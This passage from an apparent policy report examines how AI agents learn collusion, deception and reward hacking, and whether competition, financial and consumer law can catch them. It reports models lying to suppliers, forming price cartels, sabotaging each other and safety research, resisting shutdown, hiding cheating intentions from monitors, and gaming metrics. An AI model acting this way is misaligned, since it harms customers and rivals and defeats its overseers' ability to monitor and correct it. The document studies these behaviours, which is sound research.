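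When trend-following was strong, the simulated speculators still learned to inflate bubbles and sell out together without communicating, using a more elaborate version of the price-trigger strategy. They used reinforcement learning with a planning component, which estimates how today's trades will change tomorrow's opportunities. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026), a paper for a European Central Bank forum, reports that simpler Q-learning programs, which only react to past results, did not behave this way.

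That comparison suggests that better planning could make learned strategies more harmful, whereas a better learning method might remove the bias towards caution. But the scheme might fail if the trend-followers learned from their losses and stopped buying, or if the other traders had more money to bet against the bubble.

### From simulations to live markets

The Bank of England raised a related concern in April 2025 in *Financial Stability in Focus*, a report on AI in the financial system. As Treasury Today quotes it, "models might learn that stress events increase their opportunity to make profit" and act to make those events more likely. One firm's model could in principle do this alone if its trades were large enough to move the market. The report also warns that firms using more advanced AI could take similar positions and react in the same way during a crisis. This would amplify the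 crisis even if no model had learned to profit from it. The Bank describes both as possibilities and does not report having observed either.

Learning systems already operate in financial markets. Dou and colleagues note that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has approved a Nasdaq order type that uses reinforcement learning. They also report a remark by Gary Gensler, then SEC chair, that machines in high-frequency trading were already cooperating without human input. That remark is the closest this research comes to observing a live market, but it doesn't identify the traders or show that their software learned to cooperate.

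Goldstein argues that the simulations are credible guides to real markets because algorithms, unlike human volunteers, don't know they are in an experiment. That is probably true of a Q-learning program, but the simulated market still differs from a real one, partly because real investors can change their behaviour after losing money.

Goldstein also notes that researchers have no data on which traders use which algorithms, which limits what they can learn from market records. The lack of a documented case is therefore only weak evidence that learned coordination doesn't occur in live markets.

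## Do agents doing low-stakes work learn to deceive or game their goals?

In simulations, language models told or trained to win sales, votes, attention or profit have invented product details, lied to suppliers and fixed prices. The rates vary greatly between models and are low in the training experiments. Other experiments are more troubling for a law based on uses, because in them models learned to cheat on harmless tasks and then misbehaved in more serious ones.

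### How reward hacking arises

Reward hacking begins with a goal that is hard to measure. Suppose a shop wants its agent to resolve customers' complaints, but software can't easily tell whether a customer is satisfied. The shop therefore counts the complaints that the agent marks as closed within an hour. This measure works as long as the agent resolves every complaint it closes.

Suppose honest work closes 60% of complaints in time, while closing a complaint without reading it always meets the deadline. At first the agent closes one complaint in 100 unread, by chance. The shop trains the agent to imitate only the attempts that closed a complaint in time. From 100 complaints, it keeps about 59 honest attempts and one unread closure, so the share of unread closures rises from 1% to 1.7%. Each round multiplies the ratio of unread closures to honest attempts by 1/0.6, or about 1.67. After nine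 rounds the agent closes about half of all complaints unread, and after 15 rounds about 96%.

Over the first nine rounds, the score rises from 60% to 80% while the share of customers who get help within the hour falls from 59% to 30%. A manager who watches only the score would think the agent keeps improving.

Training can strengthen only behaviour the agent has already tried. A Q-learning program finds tricks by random experiment, which may take a long time. A language model has been trained on many accounts of people gaming targets, so it may try a trick much sooner. The training calculation is the same whether the agent handles complaints about crisps or about unpaid benefits.

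The best-known early case is a program that OpenAI trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners, described in *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016). The game awards points for hitting targets along the course, not for finishing. The program found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and drove in circles there, crashing into other boats and catching fire. It never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more than human players on average.

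A commercial agent's score is often closer to what its owner wants. A vending company wants profit, so it may not see a profitable lie as a fault.

### Training models to win customers, voters and readers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, used nearly the same training method as the complaints example. They had two small, openly available language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write competing sales pitches for 1,024 electronics products from Amazon. Twenty simulated customers, played by GPT-4o mini with different personalities, compared the pitches. El and Zou then trained each model on the pitch most customers preferred and the reasoning that led to it. In a second version, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the customers thought of each pitch.

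The researchers did the same with campaign statements, based on candidates' biographies, and with social media posts about news articles. They tested the trained models on new products, candidates and articles, and used GPT-4o to flag texts that misrepresented the source material. These are the results for text feedback. A gain of 5.9 points means the trained model beat its untrained version in 55.9% of comparisons.

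| Task | Model | Gain in wins (points) | False or misleading texts before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The abstract presents these changes more dramatically, pairing a 6.3% increase in sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, but the two numbers come from different training runs. The version of Llama that gained 6.3 points became 5.7% more deceptive, while the 14.0% is from the text-feedback version. The abstract's election figures (a 4.9% gain in vote share, 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric) also combine a gain by Llama with increases by Qwen. The social media figures describe only Qwen,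 whose win rate rose by 7.5 points and whose posts contained 188.6% more disinformation.

The general direction is the same after this correction. Harmful content rose in nine out of ten comparisons, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. But the absolute changes are mostly small. After training, Llama wrote about three more misleading pitches per thousand, on top of nearly 23 per thousand before training. A retailer that generated a million pitches would therefore publish roughly 3,000 more misleading ones.

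It is less clear that the models learned to deceive because it improved their results. Under one of the training methods, Qwen's misleading sales pitches increased by 57% while its sales hardly changed. Llama's posts attracted more readers while becoming more accurate. Misleading claims could increase without anything like a plan, because training may have favoured vivid, specific writing, and a model that lacks a specific fact sometimes makes one up. For example, the untrained model did not mention the material in its pitch for a watch case. After text feedback, it praised the case's "soft and flexible silicone material", a detail that is not in the product description.

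Real people also preferred the trained Llama's pitches to the untrained model's, choosing them in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. This makes it less likely that the sales gain was a quirk of the simulated customers, but it doesn't show whether the false details persuaded anyone.

The AI Act would probably treat the three tasks differently. Its high-risk list includes systems meant to influence how people vote, so a system that writes campaign material could count as high-risk, while one that writes product pitches or ordinary social media posts would not. Yet the sharpest rise in false content was in Qwen's social media posts.

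### Lying to suppliers and fixing prices

In its vending-business tests, Andon Labs uses agents that nobody has trained for the job. Each agent starts with $500 and runs the business for a simulated year, with whatever habits it acquired in general training. According to the instructions on the *Vending-Bench 2* page, the agent's employer will judge it "solely on your bank account balance". The instructions contain no pricing policy and no suggestion to lie. In the competitive version, the Arena, several agents run machines at the same location.

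The latest result is hard to interpret because the model recognised that it was being tested. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press, Claude Fable 5.2 recalled the benchmark's paper, treated suppliers and complaints as possible traps, and traded so cautiously that it came twelfth.

The September 2026 tests are more informative. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) compares three new models with earlier ones. The balances below are averages over six solo runs.

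| Model | Final balance | Dealings with suppliers | Price-fixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied | None reported |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied about rival quotes, kept goods it had not paid for | None |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented rival bids | Proposed or joined a cartel in all six Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied about rival quotes, hid duplicate shipments | None |
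| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Invented past prices and agreed terms | None, after rejecting the idea about 30 times |

Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model was working from, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up. Opus 5.5 clearly lied by that standard. It once multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that the lower figures were its previous distributor's prices. In another run, it was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00. The supplier matched the false price, so Opus 5.5 made money from the lie.

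However, GPT-6 Astra earned the most with no recorded lies, while Opus 5.5 lied and earned the least of the five. The models had the same instructions but differed in their tendency to lie, so profit pressure alone can't explain the deception.

Those habits also change abruptly between versions. The newer Opus stopped fixing prices but kept lying and refused customers' refunds. OpenAI's models got worse: GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had caught lying to suppliers, and it also sold stock it had promised to withdraw. A simulated year costs $104 in fees with GPT-6 Sol and $810 with Astra, so a vending company would have an obvious reason to switch, and doing so would not change the intended purpose, the instructions or the legal tier.

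Earlier tests show similar swings. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* describes three previous Claude models that created cartels, lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Of these behaviours, Opus 4.8 showed only price-fixing, and less of it. The next model, Fable 5, reversed some of that improvement. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that it formed price-fixing cartels in nine of 12 runs of other business simulations, compared with four of 12 for Opus 4.8. Fable 5 also engaged with other agents much more, so the difference may partly reflect its having more chances to collude.

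Opus 5 also broke 11 agreements with competitors, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for the Chinese model Kimi K3, according to TechFeed, a Japanese news aggregator relaying a TechCrunch report. After abandoning a deal with Kimi K3, it stayed silent for a week while both rivals' low prices hurt Kimi K3's business. It also set up a wholesale business that nobody had asked for and offered competitors discounts if they followed its retail prices. The number of broken agreements is a poor measure of harm to customers, who may gain when a seller breaks a deal meant to keep prices high. The wholesale scheme is more clearly bad for them.

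Sceptics have a good case that these agents are playing a game. The instructions say that only the bank balance counts, some of the simulated suppliers try to cheat, and a person who bluffs in a board game isn't necessarily dishonest at work. Inventing a rival quote is also a familiar human bargaining trick, which a model could copy from its training text rather than work out for itself. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* cautions that the simulation does not prove how the model would behave in a real business.

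According to TechFeed's summary, Petersson of Andon Labs replies that people can tell a video game from real life, but nobody has established that AI models reliably can. This is a fair reply to anyone reassured by the role-play explanation, but it isn't evidence that the behaviour carries over to real life. Whether the agent copied the bluff or worked it out matters less to the supplier, who loses the same money either way.

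Evidence from real vending machines is inconclusive. By August 2025, the seven machines that Andon Labs monitored for deception and reward hacking had served more than 500 people and sold a little over $14,000 of goods. That is enough activity to find common problems but too little to estimate how often rare ones occur.

### Agents that get in each other's way

Some harmful behaviour appears only when agents interact. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game between three to eight agents, each with the same wholesale cost and the goal of maximising its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, one opened by remarking that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Without any direct communication, they still matched one another's prices to the penny through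 a public listings board.

The first result is plain cartel behaviour. The second is weaker evidence, because sellers with equal costs would also match prices under perfect competition, and Anthropic doesn't report how far the matched prices were above cost. Anthropic attributes the tendency to collude partly to the agents' similarity, since copies of one model in the same situation tend to make the same choice. In a separate experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave a piece of a software project exactly the same name.

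In another experiment, researchers asked three copies of a Claude model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. None of them knew at first that the others existed. Over four hours, they came to treat each other as saboteurs and retaliated by locking each other's accounts, running scripts that repeatedly killed each other's processes, and planting malicious code disguised as another agent's work. One Opus 4.6 agent planned to make its program report the wrong language so that a rival's monitoring software would not target it.

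Rewriting a program is ordinary office work, and the agents' instructions did not call for sabotage. Anthropic gave the agents conflicting goals, which makes the test contrived, but it modelled the test on behaviour it had seen in real use. It ran each model 120 times and found large differences between them. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, whereas most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or not at all. Greater ability did not simply solve the problem, since agents from the Mythos family often locked the others out before making peace.

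Agents could game a score even when they settled a dispute peacefully. Several groups of Mythos 5 agents agreed to a speed contest to decide which programming language would win. In one contest, the agent working in Rust helped to choose the flawed measure it exploited. It looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The other agents accepted the result and gave up the jobs their users had assigned them.

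### Exploiting somebody else's agent

An optimiser can also learn to exploit another agent's weaknesses. Shopping assistants are an attractive target because many people delegate purchases to a few systems with the same biases. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) cites a benchmark in which Claude Sonnet 4 chose products from the top half of a list 77% of the time.

He simulated a platform that ranks products, six sellers that write descriptions and bid for prominence, and one shopping assistant. The assistant scores each product as

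U = αq − βp + B.

Here q is quality, p is price, and α and β are the assistant's weights on them. B is the total effect of the assistant's biases, such as a bonus for the top position, a badge or a cleverly worded description. Suppose both weights are 1. A good product with quality 0.90 and price 0.50 scores 0.40, and a poor one with quality 0.45 and price 0.30 scores 0.15. If the poor product's seller buys the top position, which adds 0.50, its score rises to 0.65 and the assistant becomes more likely to choose it.

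The platform and sellers used Q-learning for 20,000 rounds. They had no information about the biases and adjusted only to what earned money. Over 100 runs, the average value that consumers received (quality minus price) was 37.1% lower than in a market with honest rankings and plain descriptions. Affonso calls this vertical tacit collusion. Both sides learned to profit at the expense of the same consumers, but the term stretches the usual meaning of collusion, since a platform and its sellers are not rivals and neither reacts to the other's moves.

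Consumers lost 27.0% when only the platform learned, but gained 9.6% when only the sellers did. The gain came because better sellers had higher margins and could spend more on their descriptions, which steered the assistant towards good products. When both learned, the loss was more than double the 17.4% that adding the two effects would give. A regulator who tested the sellers' software with an honest ranking would conclude that it was good for consumers.

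Affonso then fixed the weight of bids in the platform's ranking at different values. Sellers' tactics helped consumers at weights up to 0.67 but hurt them badly at a weight of 1, when quality no longer counted. He describes this as an abrupt switch, but he tested no weights between 0.67 and 1, so the harm could also build up gradually over that range.

The bigger limitation is that the shopping assistant is a formula with fixed biases, not a language model. Most of the harm came from its preference for top positions, and the effect vanished without the biases. A developer that noticed the exploitation could retrain the assistant. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what platforms and sellers would learn if the biases persisted than of how much shoppers lose today.

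### From harmless tasks to serious ones

The harm described so far has stayed within the task. A tier system could tolerate that if a bad habit learned in sales stayed in sales, but two studies suggest that such habits may spread to other work.

In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) collected more than a thousand examples of cheating on small, harmless tasks, such as writing a poem or a simple function. In each example, the user explained how they would grade the answer, and the answer exploited the grading method. For instance, a text graded on keywords might be little more than keywords. The researchers trained four language models, including GPT-4.1, to imitate these answers.

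The models went on to game new tasks. They also tended to choose graders who knew less, and when they could write their own scoring rules, they wrote ones that gave them top marks. GPT-4.1 also picked up behaviour that had no obvious connection with grading and appeared in none of the training examples. In a minority of its answers to unrelated questions, it wrote fantasies about dictatorship or encouraged a user to poison her husband, and it sometimes tried to avoid being shut down.

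The objection about imitation applies to this experiment, because the models copied finished examples of cheating and never had to find a trick through trial and error. Training on many answers by an obvious cheat might also have taught the models to play the role of a cheat. Taylor and colleagues themselves call for tests with more realistic tasks and training.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright, Uesato and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model on programming tasks from Anthropic's real training, choosing tasks they knew a model could cheat on. One trick was to end the program before the tests ran, in a way that the grading software recorded as success. The researchers first told the model about such tricks, either through invented documents mixed into its earlier training or through instructions.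 The model then learned to use them by trial and error.

Around the time the model learned to cheat, it also began to behave worse on tests unrelated to passing programming exercises. When simply asked about its goals, it reasoned in half of its answers about hiding harmful aims behind a friendly reply. When the researchers had it work on code for their own safety research, which was meant to detect reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts. It also cooperated with people who had openly malicious plans.

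Ordinary safety training helped only partly. After the researchers rewarded good behaviour in conversations, the model behaved well in conversations but continued to misbehave when it worked as an agent. A company that checked its model only by chatting with it would have missed the problem.

Other changes to training worked better. Stopping the model from cheating prevented the spread to other misbehaviour, and so did safety training on a wider range of situations. The researchers also added one line to the training instructions to tell the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. The researchers call this method inoculation prompting, and Anthropic has begun to use it in training Claude.

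The cheating itself hardly changed, so it can't be the whole cause. The most likely explanation is that the model had learned from human writing that people who cheat tend to do other bad things too. When it broke what it took to be a rule, it began to act more like those people in other ways. The same trick broke no rule when the model had permission to use it. On this account, imitating human text is part of how the harm spreads, so it isn't a reason to dismiss the harm.

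The researchers deliberately made the set-up unfavourable. They explained the tricks to the model, picked tasks where the tricks worked and let the model use them almost every time. A normal developer would try to prevent all three. No one has shown that lying about soda prices makes a model dishonest when it is used for recruitment. A vending agent can't pass on a new habit if its underlying model isn't being trained. The habit would have to carry over to high-stakes work through training, for example if a company tuned a model on successful sales conversations and later built a hiring tool on it. The AI Act would class the hiring tool as high-risk, but not the sales product in which the model was trained.

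### What developers report about their own models

An earlier study at OpenAI found that penalising a model for revealing an intention to cheat can teach it to hide that intention. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a reasoning model on programming tasks while a second model read its written reasoning. They penalised the first model when its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. The model largely stopped stating that intention but kept cheating.

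The penalty was supposed to encourage honest work, but the model learned to avoid it by leaving its intentions out of its reasoning, which is itself a form of reward hacking. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend that developers avoid putting strong training pressure on a model's written reasoning.

Developers' general ratings can also miss behaviour that a particular job brings out. According to TechFeed, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. Five days later, Andon Labs published the vending results with the invented bids and broken agreements. The findings can both be correct, because Anthropic's figure comes from standard audits across many situations, while the vending test puts one model under sustained pressure to make money. Models are also increasingly able to detect audits. According to *Anthropic should measure the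 effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), awareness of being tested appeared to shape a choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2. Low rates in an audit are therefore reassuring about ordinary use only to the extent that ordinary use resembles the audit.

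## Can competition, financial and consumer law catch what the tiers miss?

Competition, financial and consumer law catch most lies told to customers and some kinds of collusion. They rarely catch separate pricing programs that learn to keep prices high without any contact between their owners. In financial and wholesale energy markets, firms must also control how their trading algorithms behave, a duty that petrol stations and online shops don't have.

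### Why other laws might be enough

An AI system's tier depends on its purpose, whereas competition, financial and consumer law judge what a firm does. If a pricing program learns harmful behaviour, that behaviour can therefore break one of these laws straight away. Regulators don't have to predict which uses will go wrong, and a company whose software harms nobody has no extra paperwork.

The choice of tool makes no difference either. Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, argued that if "a guy named Bob" may not collect confidential pricing plans from every firm in a market and then tell them all what to charge, an algorithm probably may not either. Her remark appears in the Third Circuit's *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026), a US appeals court ruling on hotel prices. According to the CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using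 AI agents*, a British firm is responsible for its AI agent as it would be for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. The penalty for breaking consumer law can reach 10% of the firm's worldwide turnover.

Britain's regulators have largely adopted this view. The CMA and the regulators for finance, data protection and communications work together in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). Reed Smith's *Regulators turn their attention to agentic AI* reports that in March 2026 all four agreed that most AI agents fall within existing rules. On 30 October the DRCF published *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a joint statement on how existing law applies to personal AI agents, which act for individual users. On 16 November the DRCF (2026) sent ministers a letter setting out what the regulators expect of firms that sell such agents.

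However, the forum's March paper also lists algorithmic collusion as a risk, and an agent can fall within a regulator's remit without doing anything illegal. A firm has probably broken the law if its employee lies to a customer, but nobody breaks the law when an employee checks the price across the road every morning and decides not to undercut it. Making the firm responsible for an agent that does the same would not make the pricing illegal.

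### Why competition law requires an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts read this as requiring some form of agreement, which the Third Circuit describes in phrases such as a "meeting of minds". Claimants can rely on circumstantial evidence, but showing that rivals' prices moved together isn't enough, because each firm might have chosen its price independently. They also need "plus factors", such as a motive to conspire, conduct against a firm's own interests, or signs of a traditional conspiracy.

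Evidence of motive and self-interest proves little in a market with few sellers. The court explains that such sellers may hesitate to cut prices simply because their rivals would notice and respond. Calvano and colleagues described their pricing programs as using almost exactly this strategy, and US courts don't treat it as an agreement.

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers "concerted practices" as well as agreements. In a 1972 case about dyes, the EU Court of Justice described a concerted practice as firms knowingly replacing the risks of competition with practical cooperation. The concept is broader than an agreement but still requires direct or indirect contact. In a 1975 case about sugar, the court confirmed that firms may "adapt themselves intelligently" to their competitors' conduct.

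A 1993 ruling on wood pulp added that parallel prices prove a concerted practice only if there is no other plausible explanation. Research on learned collusion could therefore help defendants, because stronger evidence that separate programs can reach high prices on their own makes it easier for a firm to argue that its prices arose that way.

The contact can be slight and can take place through software. In the *Eturas* case of 2016, the operator of a Lithuanian travel-booking system sent travel agencies a message about limiting online discounts to 3%, and the system then applied the limit. The Court of Justice held that a national court could presume that agencies aware of the message had taken part unless they had distanced themselves, for example by objecting. A vending agent that emails a rival to propose a minimum price makes far more direct contact.

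One practical reason for leaving tacit collusion alone is that a court can order managers to stop meeting their rivals, but can't sensibly order a petrol station owner to ignore the price on the sign opposite. This reason is weaker for software, because an engineer can remove rivals' prices from a program's inputs. But Bichler and colleagues found that hiding those prices from language-model agents isn't a dependable remedy. A general ban on reacting to rivals would also stop sellers from matching price cuts.

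### When rivals share pricing software

Suppose the two petrol stations charge the same high price in three situations. In the first, the owners agree on it by phone. In the second, both send private sales data to the same software company, whose program recommends a price to each. In the third, each owner runs a separate program whose only data about the other station is the price on its sign. The phone agreement is illegal, and using the separate programs is probably lawful. Recent American cases concern shared software.

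In *Cornish-Adebiyi*, hotel guests sued casino-hotels in Atlantic City and Cendyn, which supplied their pricing program, Rainmaker. The guests allege that each hotel continuously sent Rainmaker its private prices and occupancy figures. The program allegedly combined these with competitors' data and recommended room rates, which the hotels charged 90% of the time. The hotels could override a recommendation, but Cendyn allegedly discouraged this by scoring each hotel on how often it did so.

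US lawyers call this arrangement a hub-and-spoke conspiracy. The software company is the hub and the hotels are the spokes. The guests have to show a rim, an agreement that connects the hotels to one another. The trial court found no rim and dismissed the case. On 29 July 2026 the Third Circuit reversed. It found an agreement plausible because each hotel allegedly knew that its competitors were also supplying private data, and could expect them not to undercut the recommended rates.

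The court relied heavily on the economics of casinos. A casino-hotel that leaves a room empty may lose a gambler, so falling occupancy should encourage it to cut its rates. Yet the hotels allegedly rented 5% fewer rooms in 2022 than in 2019 and charged 25% more for them. The court wrote that it could think of no explanation except collusion.

There are other possible explanations. US consumer prices rose by about 14% over the same period. A program that maximised room revenue and ignored what guests spend at the tables would also set rates too high for the hotel's overall profit, even without a competitor in town. The hotels can argue these points later, because at this stage the court had to accept the guests' allegations as true. Baker McKenzie's *United States Third Circuit revives algorithmic pricing case* (2026) points out that the court did not decide whether Cendyn's tools are unlawful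 or how they work.

The Third Circuit's ruling was the first by a federal appeals court to let an algorithmic price-fixing claim survive a motion to dismiss, according to Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026). In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit had upheld the dismissal of a similar case against Cendyn and hotels in Las Vegas. Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026), in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino Hotels*, see a potential conflict between the two rulings. The conflict may be narrower than it looks, because on appeal the Las Vegas claimants no longer argued that the hotels had agreed with one another and relied instead on each hotel's licence to use the software.

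The Third Circuit's reasoning doesn't extend easily to collusion that algorithms learn separately, because it depends on pooled private data and on the hotels' knowledge of the pooling. The International Center for Law & Economics, which supported the defendants, asked the court whether petrol stations that use spreadsheets with the same pricing formulas would also break the law. The court replied that the guests alleged much more than a shared formula. Although the hotels had adopted Rainmaker at different times over 14 years, the court did note that collusion could begin long after a firm installs the software, because AI tools adapt to new data.

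The US Justice Department's settlement with RealPage, which marketed its rental-pricing tool as a way to raise rents, also focuses on private data. Under the terms announced in November 2025, RealPage's software may no longer use competitors' private data to set rents. Any private data used to train its models must be at least 12 months old. RealPage must also remove or redesign features that limited price cuts or aligned rivals' prices, and accept a court-appointed monitor.

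These rules are unusually specific about how pricing software may work, and they would probably make it harder for landlords to coordinate. But they would have changed little in the simulations of learned collusion, where programs reached high prices using only their own results and competitors' public prices.

California went further with AB 325, a law in force since January 2026. It defines a common pricing algorithm as any method, used by two or more people, that relies on competitor data, public or private, to influence a price. The law prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy, and bars coercing someone into adopting the price it recommends. It also makes lawsuits easier to start, because claimants don't have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action.

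That lower hurdle should help claimants get access to a firm's software and emails, but to win they still have to prove a conspiracy or coercion. Shops that use different programs don't share a pricing algorithm. If two shops each connect the same language model to their own price records, they might share one on a broad reading of the definition, but neither has conspired with or coerced the other.

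Many shops will probably use the same few AI suppliers. *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026*, a study of AI agents by the French competition authority (Autorité de la concurrence), reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together had more than 84% of the global market in May 2026. Anthropic's experiments suggest that copies of one model tend to make the same choices, so competing agents could behave alike without exchanging data. A supplier could then resemble the hub of a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, but there would be no agreement among the competing shops.

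British enforcement has started with shared data too. TLT's *CMA focus on AI and competition law* reports that the CMA is investigating hotels for allegedly sharing pricing data through a tool run by CoStar, a data company that is also under investigation. Bristows, a law firm, advises businesses to set clear limits on pricing agents, monitor them and step in quickly if they might be coordinating prices. The advice is sensible, but competition law doesn't necessarily penalise a firm that ignores it if the firm's agent learns independently.

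### Abuse of dominance without an agreement

Article 102 of the same EU treaty prohibits firms from abusing a dominant position, even if they have made no agreement. Several firms can hold such a position together. On 3 September 2026 the European Commission adopted its first full guidelines on how dominant firms unlawfully exclude competitors, replacing guidance from 2009, according to its *Application of Article 102 TFEU* page. The Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026) confirm that tacit coordination can be enough to create collective dominance.

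The Commission looks for four conditions:

- The firms can reach a common understanding of how to coordinate, such as following a price leader.
- Each can see whether the others are keeping to it.
- A credible deterrent makes it unattractive to break away.
- Competitors and customers can't easily disrupt the arrangement.

Algorithms could help with the first two. The Commission says that algorithms from platforms or other outside suppliers may let quite different firms coordinate, and that AI can make a market easier to observe. It adds that growing use of algorithms "may lead to more findings of collective dominance", but acknowledges that authorities have rarely used Article 102 against tacit coordination.

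The third condition returns to the dispute over whether pricing programs punish price cuts. The Commission doesn't require evidence that anyone has made a threat or carried one out, and the prospect of a return to normal competition may be enough to deter price cuts. The programs that Calvano and colleagues studied would probably meet this standard, since a single price cut usually reduced the profits of the program that made it. A defendant could cite Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, who found that similar programs missed a longer and much more profitable plan of undercutting. If programs keep prices high only because they failed to explore other strategies, nothing deters a price cut, so collective dominance is harder to establish even though customers pay just as much.

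Dominance is also lawful in itself, so an authority has to find an abuse. The European Commission's guidelines are about conduct that shuts out competitors, whereas two petrol stations that keep prices high mainly exploit their customers. Article 102 can cover excessive prices too, and the Commission's analysis of dominance applies to those cases. But successful cases tend to involve very large overcharges. In 2021, for example, the drug company Aspen settled a Commission investigation by cutting its prices for six cancer medicines by an average of 73%. In the standard pricing experiment, a cut of only 17% would restore the competitive price.

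The guidelines would apply more directly if two programs learned to drive out each newcomer with a price war. The Commission generally doesn't require proof that a dominant firm intended to harm competition, which makes it easier to act against strategies that nobody chose. One form of predatory pricing does require proof of intent, and it is unclear what evidence could show a program's intent.

A few authorities can act against high prices without proving that anyone broke the law. After a market investigation, the CMA can order changes if it finds that features of a market harm competition. Germany's competition authority has had a similar power since 2023. An authority could use these powers to change what data pricing programs can access or how often sellers may adjust prices. These powers are probably the best existing tool against tacit collusion, although each investigation covers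 only particular markets and can take well over a year.

### Duties to test trading algorithms

EU financial law already takes a different approach from the AI Act's tiers. Under the Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID II), a firm has special duties if a computer algorithm automatically decides details of its orders, such as the timing, price or quantity, with little or no human involvement. These duties depend on how the system operates, whatever the reason for the trade, but they apply only in the financial sector.

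A 2017 regulation requires firms to test a trading algorithm before deploying or substantially updating it. The tests must check that the algorithm doesn't behave in unintended ways, doesn't contribute to disorderly trading and still works when markets are under stress. The firm must first release the algorithm within preset limits. It must then monitor trading in real time, be able to cancel all outstanding orders at once, check for signs of market manipulation and review its systems every year.

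The AI Act requires none of this for a pricing or bidding agent outside its high-risk class. But the financial rules came mainly from worries about runaway orders and sudden crashes, so they may miss learned coordination. The cautious speculators in the simulations by Dou, Goldstein and Ji would probably pass, because they placed smaller orders than they would have under competition and caused no disorder. Their behaviour arose when they traded against rivals that were also learning, and the regulation doesn't specifically require a firm to test its algorithm under those conditions.

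Market-abuse law covers some of what testing misses, and it often doesn't require intent. Under the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, trades or orders count as manipulation if they are likely to give misleading signals or to fix a price at an abnormal or artificial level. Traders can defend themselves by showing they had legitimate reasons and followed an accepted market practice. The authority doesn't have to prove anyone planned the result, so a firm can be liable for a strategy its algorithm discovered. However, EU rules on criminal penalties focus on intentional manipulation, and the main US provisions require some form of intent or recklessness.

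Financial law helps more with some learned strategies than others. Traders that inflate a bubble and sell to trend-followers have arguably created an artificial price, although a regulator would need evidence of what the asset was really worth. Traders that hold back their orders are harder to reach, because they send no false signal and have no general duty to use everything they know.

The EU has extended similar rules to wholesale energy. Since 2024, its regulation on energy market integrity has required firms that use algorithmic trading in electricity or gas to keep effective risk controls and notify their regulator. The regulation also prohibits market manipulation, which the EU's energy regulators say can include holding back generating capacity without good reason. A firm whose bidding program learned to keep a plant idle could therefore break the law even if it did not coordinate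 with rivals. Of the five test cases, the electricity bidder has the most relevant legal duties, even though the AI Act does not class it as high-risk.

### False statements that nobody wrote

Consumer law comes closest to the ideal of judging conduct whatever its cause. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits false statements that are likely to lead an average consumer to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. This covers statements about availability, so a sales agent's false claim that only one item is left can breach the directive even if the shop didn't know about it.

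The Court of Justice has confirmed this in two rulings. In 2013 it considered a travel agency that had advertised exclusive access to certain hotels. The claim was false because the hotels had broken their promise of exclusivity, but the court held that the agency's care was no defence. In a 2015 case, a Hungarian cable company had mistakenly given one customer the wrong dates for a bill. The court held that this could be a misleading practice even though it was unintentional and affected only one person.

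Unlike the AI Act's ban on deceptive techniques, ordinary consumer law doesn't require significant harm, so it covers a lie about a chocolate bar as well as one about a pension plan. It also doesn't matter what the agent believed, because the test concerns the statement and its likely effect on the customer.

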